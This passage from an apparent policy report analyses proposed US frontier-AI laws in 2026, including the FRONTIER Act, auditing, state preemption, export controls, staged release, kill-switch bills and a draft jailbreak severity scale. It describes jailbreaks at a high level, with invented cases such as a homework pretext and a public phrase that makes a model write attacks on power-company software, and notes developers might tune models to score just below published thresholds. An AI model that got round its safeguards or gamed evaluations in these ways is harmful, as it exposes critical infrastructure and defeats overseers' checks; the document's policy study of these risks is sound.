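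LawAI called the draft the best federal attempt so far but opposed passing it as written, wanting narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. Obernolte and Trahan's next version somewhat narrowed preemption and strengthened federal powers.

### What the FRONTIER Act requires

Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on July 23 with five original cosponsors, including Trahan. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes another cosponsor, the Florida Republican Scott Franklin, as saying that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way". The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) accordingly divides developers into three tiers:

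- A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. It must publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents.
- A large frontier developer has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. It must register, publish a safety plan, hire an auditor every year and report every three months on the risks of its in-house models.
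- A very large frontier developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It must also retain a licensed IVO.

SB 53 largely lets a developer decide what its safety plan contains. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new under secretary of commerce for AI security would set minimum requirements for the plans, so a developer could not comply by publishing a weak plan and following it.

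The bill's list of incidents is also wider. It includes any loss of control over a frontier model and any unauthorised access to its weights, whether or not anyone is hurt. The Hugging Face break-in would clearly have counted as an incident. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

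Registration is simple. A large developer names its owners, offices and contacts, pays a fee and renews the filing each year. It may not develop or operate a frontier model without a current filing, and each day of default costs $10,000. The bill does not require officials to accept a filing before it takes effect, so they could not delay a model by holding up its paperwork, as Chinese regulators do. But officials prescribe the form and set the fee, which gives them a little room to obstruct developers.

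*Congress moves at tech pace*, an online essay, calls the FRONTIER Act "a visibility bill at heart" but notes that it also allows emergency orders. If the commerce secretary finds that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, he may suspend or restrict its development, release or in-house use. A first, provisional order can last 45 days, during which courts may hear only constitutional challenges to it. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it by making a new finding. He must give written reasons and tell Congress within three days. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day.

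The bill would make this procedure the only lawful way for the government to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. It might not prevent another letter like the one Anthropic received in June, because Lutnick based that letter on possible diversion to foreign military intelligence, and a future secretary could argue that this is a different ground.

| Measure | Main trigger | Information | Incident deadline | Power to act | Effect on state law |
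|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue | Safety plan, release reports, incidents, in-house risks | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Fines up to $1 million per violation | State may accept a federal reporting standard |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | As California | Safety plan, release reports, incidents, ownership | 72 hours | Fines up to $3 million for repeat violations | None |
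| Illinois SB 315 | As California | As New York, plus audits | 72 hours | As New York | None |
| Great American AI Act draft | As California | Safety plan, release reports, incidents, in-house risks, audits | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Fines up to $1 million a day, injunctions | Three-year bar on laws about model development |
| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 operations, with more duties for bigger companies | As the June draft, plus ownership | 72 hours, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Fines, injunctions, emergency orders | Lasting bar on state rules about transparency, audits and incidents |
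| SAFE AI Act outline | Frontier developers | Safety plan, incidents, outside checks | None in the sponsors' statement | Civil penalties, emergency authority | States may set stronger rules |

### Whether officials would learn in time

Unlike BIS's 2024 proposal, none of these laws and bills requires developers to notify officials of a planned training run. A developer may publish its report on a new model at the moment of release, so officials may get no advance notice. The state filings and the FRONTIER Act's register identify companies that officials already know about.

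The quarterly summaries partly fill the gap because they cover models that a company uses before releasing them. But a summary can be three months old when the next one arrives, and an audit can be six months old, which is a long time at the pace METR measured. The FRONTIER Act therefore requires an IVO to report within seven days if new abilities invalidate its earlier findings, and to alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

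In 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview first to selected partners. Under the bill, a developer that releases a model confidentially for security reasons may delay its public report but must send it to the under secretary by the time the partners get access. If the bill had been in force, officials would have had Anthropic's risk assessments when the partners got access, but no sooner.

The jailbreak of Fable 5 would probably not have counted as an incident. Bypassing a model's safeguards is on the list only if catastrophic harm follows or someone loses control of the model, so the White House would still have relied on Amazon to mention it. The cryptographic discoveries of December are not on the list either, though they might have appeared in a quarterly summary. A duty to report serious jailbreaks, using the severity scale that developers are drafting, would cover the Fable 5 jailbreak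 and add little burden.

The bill would also take effect slowly. Only the emergency power and the reports on new models would apply from the start. Safety plans, audits and registration would begin a year after enactment. The requirement for very large developers to use an IVO would start a year after the under secretary licensed the first IVO able to do the work, so if nobody qualified, it would never start. If the under secretary took the full 180 days to write the licensing rules and licensed an IVO the same day, very large developers would first need one about 18 months after enactment. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of tasks that models can handle would double five times before then.

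The under secretary could raise the compute and revenue thresholds but never lower them. This would protect small companies from a regulator expanding its reach. But algorithms keep improving, and once a dangerous model can be trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

### Small and fast developers

A start-up that trains a very large model but has little revenue would have few duties under the FRONTIER Act. It would publish a report at release and tell officials about serious incidents. Unless the under secretary asks for more, an incident report needs only the date, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved in-house use. Even a small team can file that in three days, and the developer can amend it later. The June draft exempted companies with less than $50 million in revenue altogether.

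The FRONTIER Act's exemption for low revenue creates the loophole that critics of revenue tests predict. A laboratory that has spent $8 billion on AI and earned $40 million over three years would remain in the lowest tier, which requires no safety plan, audit or registration. Moving laboratories out of that tier for either high revenue or high spending, instead of requiring both, would close the loophole without affecting small companies.

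Another clause might unintentionally cover some companies. The bill counts the compute used in the original training together with any later changes "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". On a broad reading, a small firm that downloads a very large open-weight model and trains it a little further has trained a frontier model and would have to publish a report. Congress could avoid this by setting a minimum for the added training, as the Diffusion Rule did.

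A fast developer would not have to wait for anyone's approval, which avoids most of the objections to licensing. It would need a new report for each "substantial modification", such as a new feature that calls for a fresh assessment of catastrophic risk. The under secretary's definition of that term would matter a lot to a company that changes its models every week, although such a company could reuse most of its previous report. A provisional order would do far more harm, since a company could lose 45 days of sales before a court examined the evidence.

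### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

The FRONTIER Act provides for two kinds of auditor, and the developer hires and pays both. A large developer's auditor needs no licence and checks whether the company has followed its own safety plan. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. Very large developers need a licensed IVO as well, which also judges whether their precautions are adequate.

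Even if fees tied to results are banned, auditors still have their main incentive to be lenient, because a developer can replace a strict auditor when the contract ends. Financial auditors face the same temptation, but they usually have many clients. If about five developers need IVOs, an auditor that loses one loses about a fifth of its potential clients.

The bill does contain some protections. An IVO must send its report to the developer and the under secretary at the same time, so the developer cannot ask for changes first. The under secretary can order a second assessment to check the findings. An IVO can lose its licence if a model it approved turns out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO had warned the developer and recommended a suitable remedy. The Government Accountability Office would report each year on whether the auditors were independent.

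Another clause weakens these incentives by barring lawsuits against an IVO over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed. The only exception is for death or serious injury resulting from wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some limit on liability, few firms would agree to assess a product that might do billions of dollars of damage. But a limit this broad leaves losing its licence as almost the only penalty an IVO would face for careless work.

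The standard that IVOs must apply is also hard to use. A developer's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so an auditor would have to estimate the benefits of a general-purpose model. The need for this calculation makes testing AI very different from testing a drug. A popular and profitable model could also be allowed to pose more risk than an obscure one. Judging only the risks, against published limits, would be easier and would give a lenient auditor less room to approve a paying client.

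OpenAI's blueprint for federal regulation likewise relies on private assessors, along with a check involving CAISI and liability for severe harm. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) questions whether private assessors are the best choice, because with only about five frontier laboratories, a government assessor might be faster and more independent than a new private industry. The institute also notes that the check's strength would depend on CAISI's capacity to keep up with every release, and calls the liability principle too vague to work as it stands.

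The institute has the better argument on independence but not on present capacity, because CAISI's current budget would not pay for continuous assessment of five companies. The $100 million a year in the June draft might have been enough, but the FRONTIER Act contains no such sum. As a compromise, developers could pay fees to the Commerce Department, which would choose and pay the auditors. The companies would bear the cost but could not dismiss an auditor for being strict.

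### Preemption as a bargain

Developers want a single national rule, and many members of Congress want enforceable duties, so the obvious compromise is a federal law that provides both. The hardest part has been deciding how much state law to displace. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year pause on state AI laws from a budget bill. The proposal included no federal rules to replace the state laws.

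The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing obligations on developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reporting. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI and set rules for their own purchases. State attorneys general could receive the federal reports and sue developers that broke the federal law. But the bar has no end date, whereas the June draft limited it to three years.

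The bill's ban on state laws would also take effect before most of the federal duties. States could no longer enforce SB 53's requirement for a safety plan once the bill became law, but the federal requirement would begin up to a year later. The ban applies to laws that impose "new" obligations, which might exempt existing laws, but the bill also forbids states to "enforce" such laws, which suggests that existing ones are covered. The bill could resolve this with a sentence keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement began.

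The case for preemption rests more on the laws states may pass than on those they have. The three existing laws are very similar, and a developer that can report an incident within 72 hours can meet all their ordinary deadlines. California can also accept compliance with a federal reporting standard in place of its own. But Michigan is considering a bill that would require outside audits, and fifty different audit regimes would burden developers, which is a reason to preempt state audit rules once working federal ones exist.

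Americans for Responsible Innovation would limit preemption to a narrow federal function and let courts resolve doubts in favour of the states. The group also opposes treating compliance with federal rules as a defence against lawsuits. In November Trahan proposed revisions to the FRONTIER Act that move towards this position. They would make federal law a minimum that states could add to, allow officials to issue corrective orders and create an Office of AI Security.

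The SAFE AI Act, outlined by Representatives Sara Jacobs (D-California), Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) and Don Beyer (D-Virginia), would also set a federal floor that states could exceed. The outline, described in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), combines safety plans and incident reports with civil penalties and emergency powers. Maloy stressed that it "leaves room for Utah and other states". A floor protects state experiments, but it removes the main benefit developers stood to gain from a federal law.

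In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make it legally harder than it is now to block a dangerous release. If he is right, the draft is hard to reconcile with Amodei's call in June for a power to block releases.

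### Prospects after the November elections

Congress had enacted none of these federal proposals by early December. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed lapses, so the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act would have to reintroduce it. The SAFE AI Act is further behind, as Beyer and his colleagues had not finished the text by November 19, when he was still asking experts for comments. A deal in the last weeks of the session would also have to pass the Senate, where talks between Cruz and Klobuchar had stalled before the election.

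The new Congress will face the same disagreement over state law. President Trump's administration has asked Congress for a light national framework that overrides burdensome state laws, and in December 2025 he ordered the creation of a task force to challenge such laws in court. He is unlikely to welcome a bill that adds federal duties and leaves every state rule in place. Many Democrats and safety groups would oppose a bill that removes state rules in return for weak federal duties. A bill that preempts state rules only in areas where federal rules are already working has the best chance of satisfying both sides. Until Congress passes such a bill, the states will set the binding American rules on safety plans and incident reports.

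## Narrower controls with published rules

The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 through a private letter to one company, so other developers could only guess which abilities might get their own models restricted. Several proposals would keep the power to restrict a model but require officials to set more of the terms in advance, such as what triggers a restriction, who keeps access and when the restriction ends.

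### Listing the dangerous abilities

Mayer Brown suggested that once officials have identified the technical parameters that worry them, BIS could publish those parameters under 0Y521, a temporary classification available under its existing rules. All developers would then know where the threshold lies.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created the category for items, typically new technologies, that its control list does not yet cover. *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (2012) requires the Defense and State Departments to agree to each entry. Each item must either give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage or be controlled for foreign policy reasons. The control begins when BIS publishes a description of the item and lapses after a year unless BIS extends it. BIS can extend it twice, by a year each time, if the government has proposed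 the same control to an international body such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which the United States and other countries coordinate export controls. Any further extension requires a published finding that it serves national security or foreign policy.

BIS has used the category for AI before. In January 2020 it listed software for training a neural network to find objects in satellite images and similar data. Akin Gump's *BIS Publishes a Temporary Unilateral Control on a Type of Machine Learning* (2020) called this the first dual-use export control explicitly for a kind of AI software. Only programs with all four listed features needed a licence, so a company could check its product against the list. But BIS had not defined "geospatial", so a company could not be sure whether the term covered the laser scans that a self-driving car makes of a street.

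An entry for AI models would need parameters that developers can measure before launch. Training compute is easy to measure but a poor guide to hacking skill, so a score on a public test would be better. For example, a threshold of 50 per cent on ExploitBench would have covered Mythos Preview, which scored 57, but not an American model as weak as GLM-5.2, which scored 21. A developer whose model was approaching the threshold could apply for licences and work out which foreign employees needed them before setting a launch date.

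Foreign governments would also learn from the entry which ability American officials consider an advantage, and they could use public test scores to identify which companies' models were worth stealing. For hacking, this adds little to what developers already announce. It would matter much more for an ability that the public does not know about. If, before the December disclosure, BIS had listed models that could break a particular cipher, it would have revealed that the cipher could be broken. BIS can withhold its reasons, as it did in 2020, but it has to describe the item.

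Developers might also train a model to score just below a published threshold. Officials could prevent this by keeping the test questions secret, but then developers could not run the test themselves. They would have to ask officials about each unfinished model, which Trump's June order already allows them to do.

Listing model weights would not settle whether remote access is an export. The 2020 control covered showing source code to foreigners in the United States but not giving them object code, and a listing of weights would likewise probably not cover customers who only send prompts. The category also requires no licence for Canada, so a control of this kind would not have restricted Legion's Canadian staff.

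Developers would have few ways to challenge an entry, because BIS excludes the category from its normal appeals process. In *BIS Publishes Final Regulation Creating 0Y521 ECCNs*, Arent Fox noted BIS's reply that anyone may ask it to amend or revoke a regulation, and wondered whether BIS had ever granted such a request. Controls can also outlast the one-year limit. The 2020 control lasted three years because the pandemic kept the Wassenaar Arrangement from properly considering the American proposal, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022).

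CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, a copy of the list from June 2026, contains no AI model. In November, BIS moved further from a published control by deleting its separate entry for model weights. But the document that deleted the entry also included a chip rule, which shows that BIS can publish rules quickly. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS filed the chip rule on November 16 and put it into effect three days later, with public comments open until January 19.

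### Releasing a model in stages

Commerce's letter of June 26, which let more than 100 American organisations use Mythos 5 again, is a useful model for staged release. Anthropic said they "operate and defend critical infrastructure", but officials published no criteria for choosing them and no date for deciding about the rest.

A standing policy would need both. The criteria could favour organisations that maintain widely used software, because their repairs also protect people who don't use the model, whereas a bank that checks its own systems mainly protects itself. Applicants would have to show that they could keep their access secure, and officials would explain any refusal. The policy should also allow for defenders in allied countries. In October, Conner was still asking whether the unpublished August framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

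The time limit could be based on how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones in hacking, which is four to seven months, because early access is of little use once attackers can download a comparable model. OpenAI's 13-day preview of GPT-5.6 was much shorter than that, but security professionals still had to apply for Mythos 5.1 almost four months after Mythos 5 came out.

The main complaint about staged release is that whoever picks the partners can favour some companies over others. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could hold back one company's model while letting a competitor, "perhaps one in which he or his family has invested", release its own. Even honest officials would affect competition, because a security firm with two months' exclusive use of the best model for finding flaws could win clients from firms without it.

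Leaving the choice to developers would not solve the problem of favouritism. Anthropic picked the first Mythos partners itself, including the cloud division of Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Published criteria would make favouritism easier to spot, and a short time limit would reduce the value of any favour. Officials could also publish the partners' names, as Anthropic did for its launch partners in April.

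### Scoring a jailbreak

Officials also need a way to decide when a failure of a model's safeguards is serious enough to justify a restriction. The jailbreak severity scale that Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others could provide one. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* notes that the scale is modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws.

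The draft has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The scorer rates the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the results. Capability gain over existing tools scores highest if the model's answers match an expert's work or greatly speed it up. Breadth scores zero if the technique works on only one vulnerability. Ease of weaponization scores higher the less skill with AI models an attacker needs. Discoverability gets full marks if the technique is public, and none if it took months of specialist work or a trusted researcher is keeping it confidential.

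Two invented cases show how this works. In the mild one, a student tells a model that a security question is homework, and the model points out a flaw in an old program that free tools can also find. The student posts the trick online. In the severe one, someone posts a phrase that makes a model write attacks on many kinds of software used by power companies. The attacks are as good as a leading expert's and work the first time.

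| Axis | Mild case | Severe case |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero, because free tools find the same flaw | Highest |
| Breadth | Not counted | High |
| Ease of weaponization | Not counted | High |
| Discoverability | Not counted | Highest, because the phrase is public |
| Result | CJS-0 | CJS-4 |

In the mild case it makes no difference that the trick is easy and public, because a zero for capability gain ends the scoring.

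The draft is meant to guide developers' responses and does not cover when a government should act. A law could attach duties to the levels. For example, a developer might only have to record a jailbreak at CJS-0 or CJS-1, but have to report one at CJS-3 to officials within a day and fix it by a set date. The law could let officials restrict a model only for a CJS-4 jailbreak that the developer had not yet blocked. But officials would need to act before an attack, and Anthropic's example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastating effect on power grids or banks.

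A jailbreak's score can fall as other tools improve, even if the model stays the same. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have counted as severe. It would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. Each strong open-weight model would therefore lower the scores of jailbreaks in closed models. Such scores are useful for deciding whether a restriction would still keep anything from attackers, but a lower score would not mean that attackers had become less dangerous.

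Anthropic maintains that weaker models could match the jailbroken Fable. If so, the technique might have scored zero for capability gain in June, ending the scoring before anyone considered the officials' fear that it could unlock much more. The draft does allow for such fears, because the scorer can raise the calculated level but not lower it. Reasons to raise it include a weakness that will take a long time to fix or that becomes worse in combination with other jailbreaks.

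This protects against a company arguing a high score down, but a developer that helped write the scale could still initially score a jailbreak of its own model too low. The choice of comparison models matters most, and Anthropic made that choice itself in June. It would be fairer for CAISI to choose the models and score the jailbreak separately, and for the higher score to stand until the two sides agree.

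### Limits on emergency orders

No scale or list will cover every danger, so most proposals also include an emergency power. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) warned that lawmakers who want kill switches have not made clear who would use them, on what, and when.

The AI Kill Switch Act gives at least partial answers. The homeland security secretary would issue the order after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The secretary could do so only after a serious incident. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* gives as examples a loss of control and unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. The jailbreak of Fable probably would not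 have qualified. The secretary could order a company to suspend particular accounts instead of shutting down the whole model.

Under the bill text published by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order. The secretary then has five days to decide, according to a summary by PolicyRisk, and the company has 60 days to seek review in court. A developer would get an answer within about a week, but from the official who issued the order. The secretary would also have to report each order, and the finding behind it, to Congress. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders, by contrast, could run for 45 days without ordinary court review.

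The Center for American Progress wants disclosure and court review to apply to any restriction on a model, whatever legal power officials use. This would stop them from avoiding the FRONTIER Act's limits by presenting an order as an export control. It also wants to require officials to write down their reasons before they act, which the Pentagon failed to do when it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

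### When officials have only hours

Suppose an informant tells an intelligence agency on a Saturday night that a foreign group has jailbroken an American model and will use it to attack hospitals by morning. Officials cannot reveal how they know without endangering the informant.

A 0Y521 entry would be too slow because two other departments would have to agree to it and BIS normally shows drafts to its industry advisers. Publishing the entry would also warn the attackers. The severity scale would help if officials could describe the jailbreak to the developer without naming their source. Anthropic says it is setting up a team to watch around the clock for reports of important jailbreaks, and that team might block the technique that night or close the group's accounts.

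If that failed, officials would need the power to restrict the model at once, on evidence the developer could not see. A list of trusted partners would limit the damage, because the hospitals' security suppliers could keep using the model while everyone else lost it. Commerce's first letter in June included no such list.

The secret evidence is harder to handle than the deadline. Officials could show it privately to a judge and to the congressional intelligence committees, and give the developer an unclassified summary. But judges often defer to the government on national security, so a short expiry may protect the developer more than a hearing would. An order could lapse after seven days unless officials produced new evidence or the developer had failed to fix the problem. A mistaken order would then cost the developer a week of sales. Renewal would have to depend on the danger itself, whereas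 BIS granted extensions of the 2020 software control because international talks were running late.

A dishonest official could still invent a threat and take a model away for a week. But the official would first have to sign a dated statement of the evidence, which a judge or a later Congress could check against the intelligence files.
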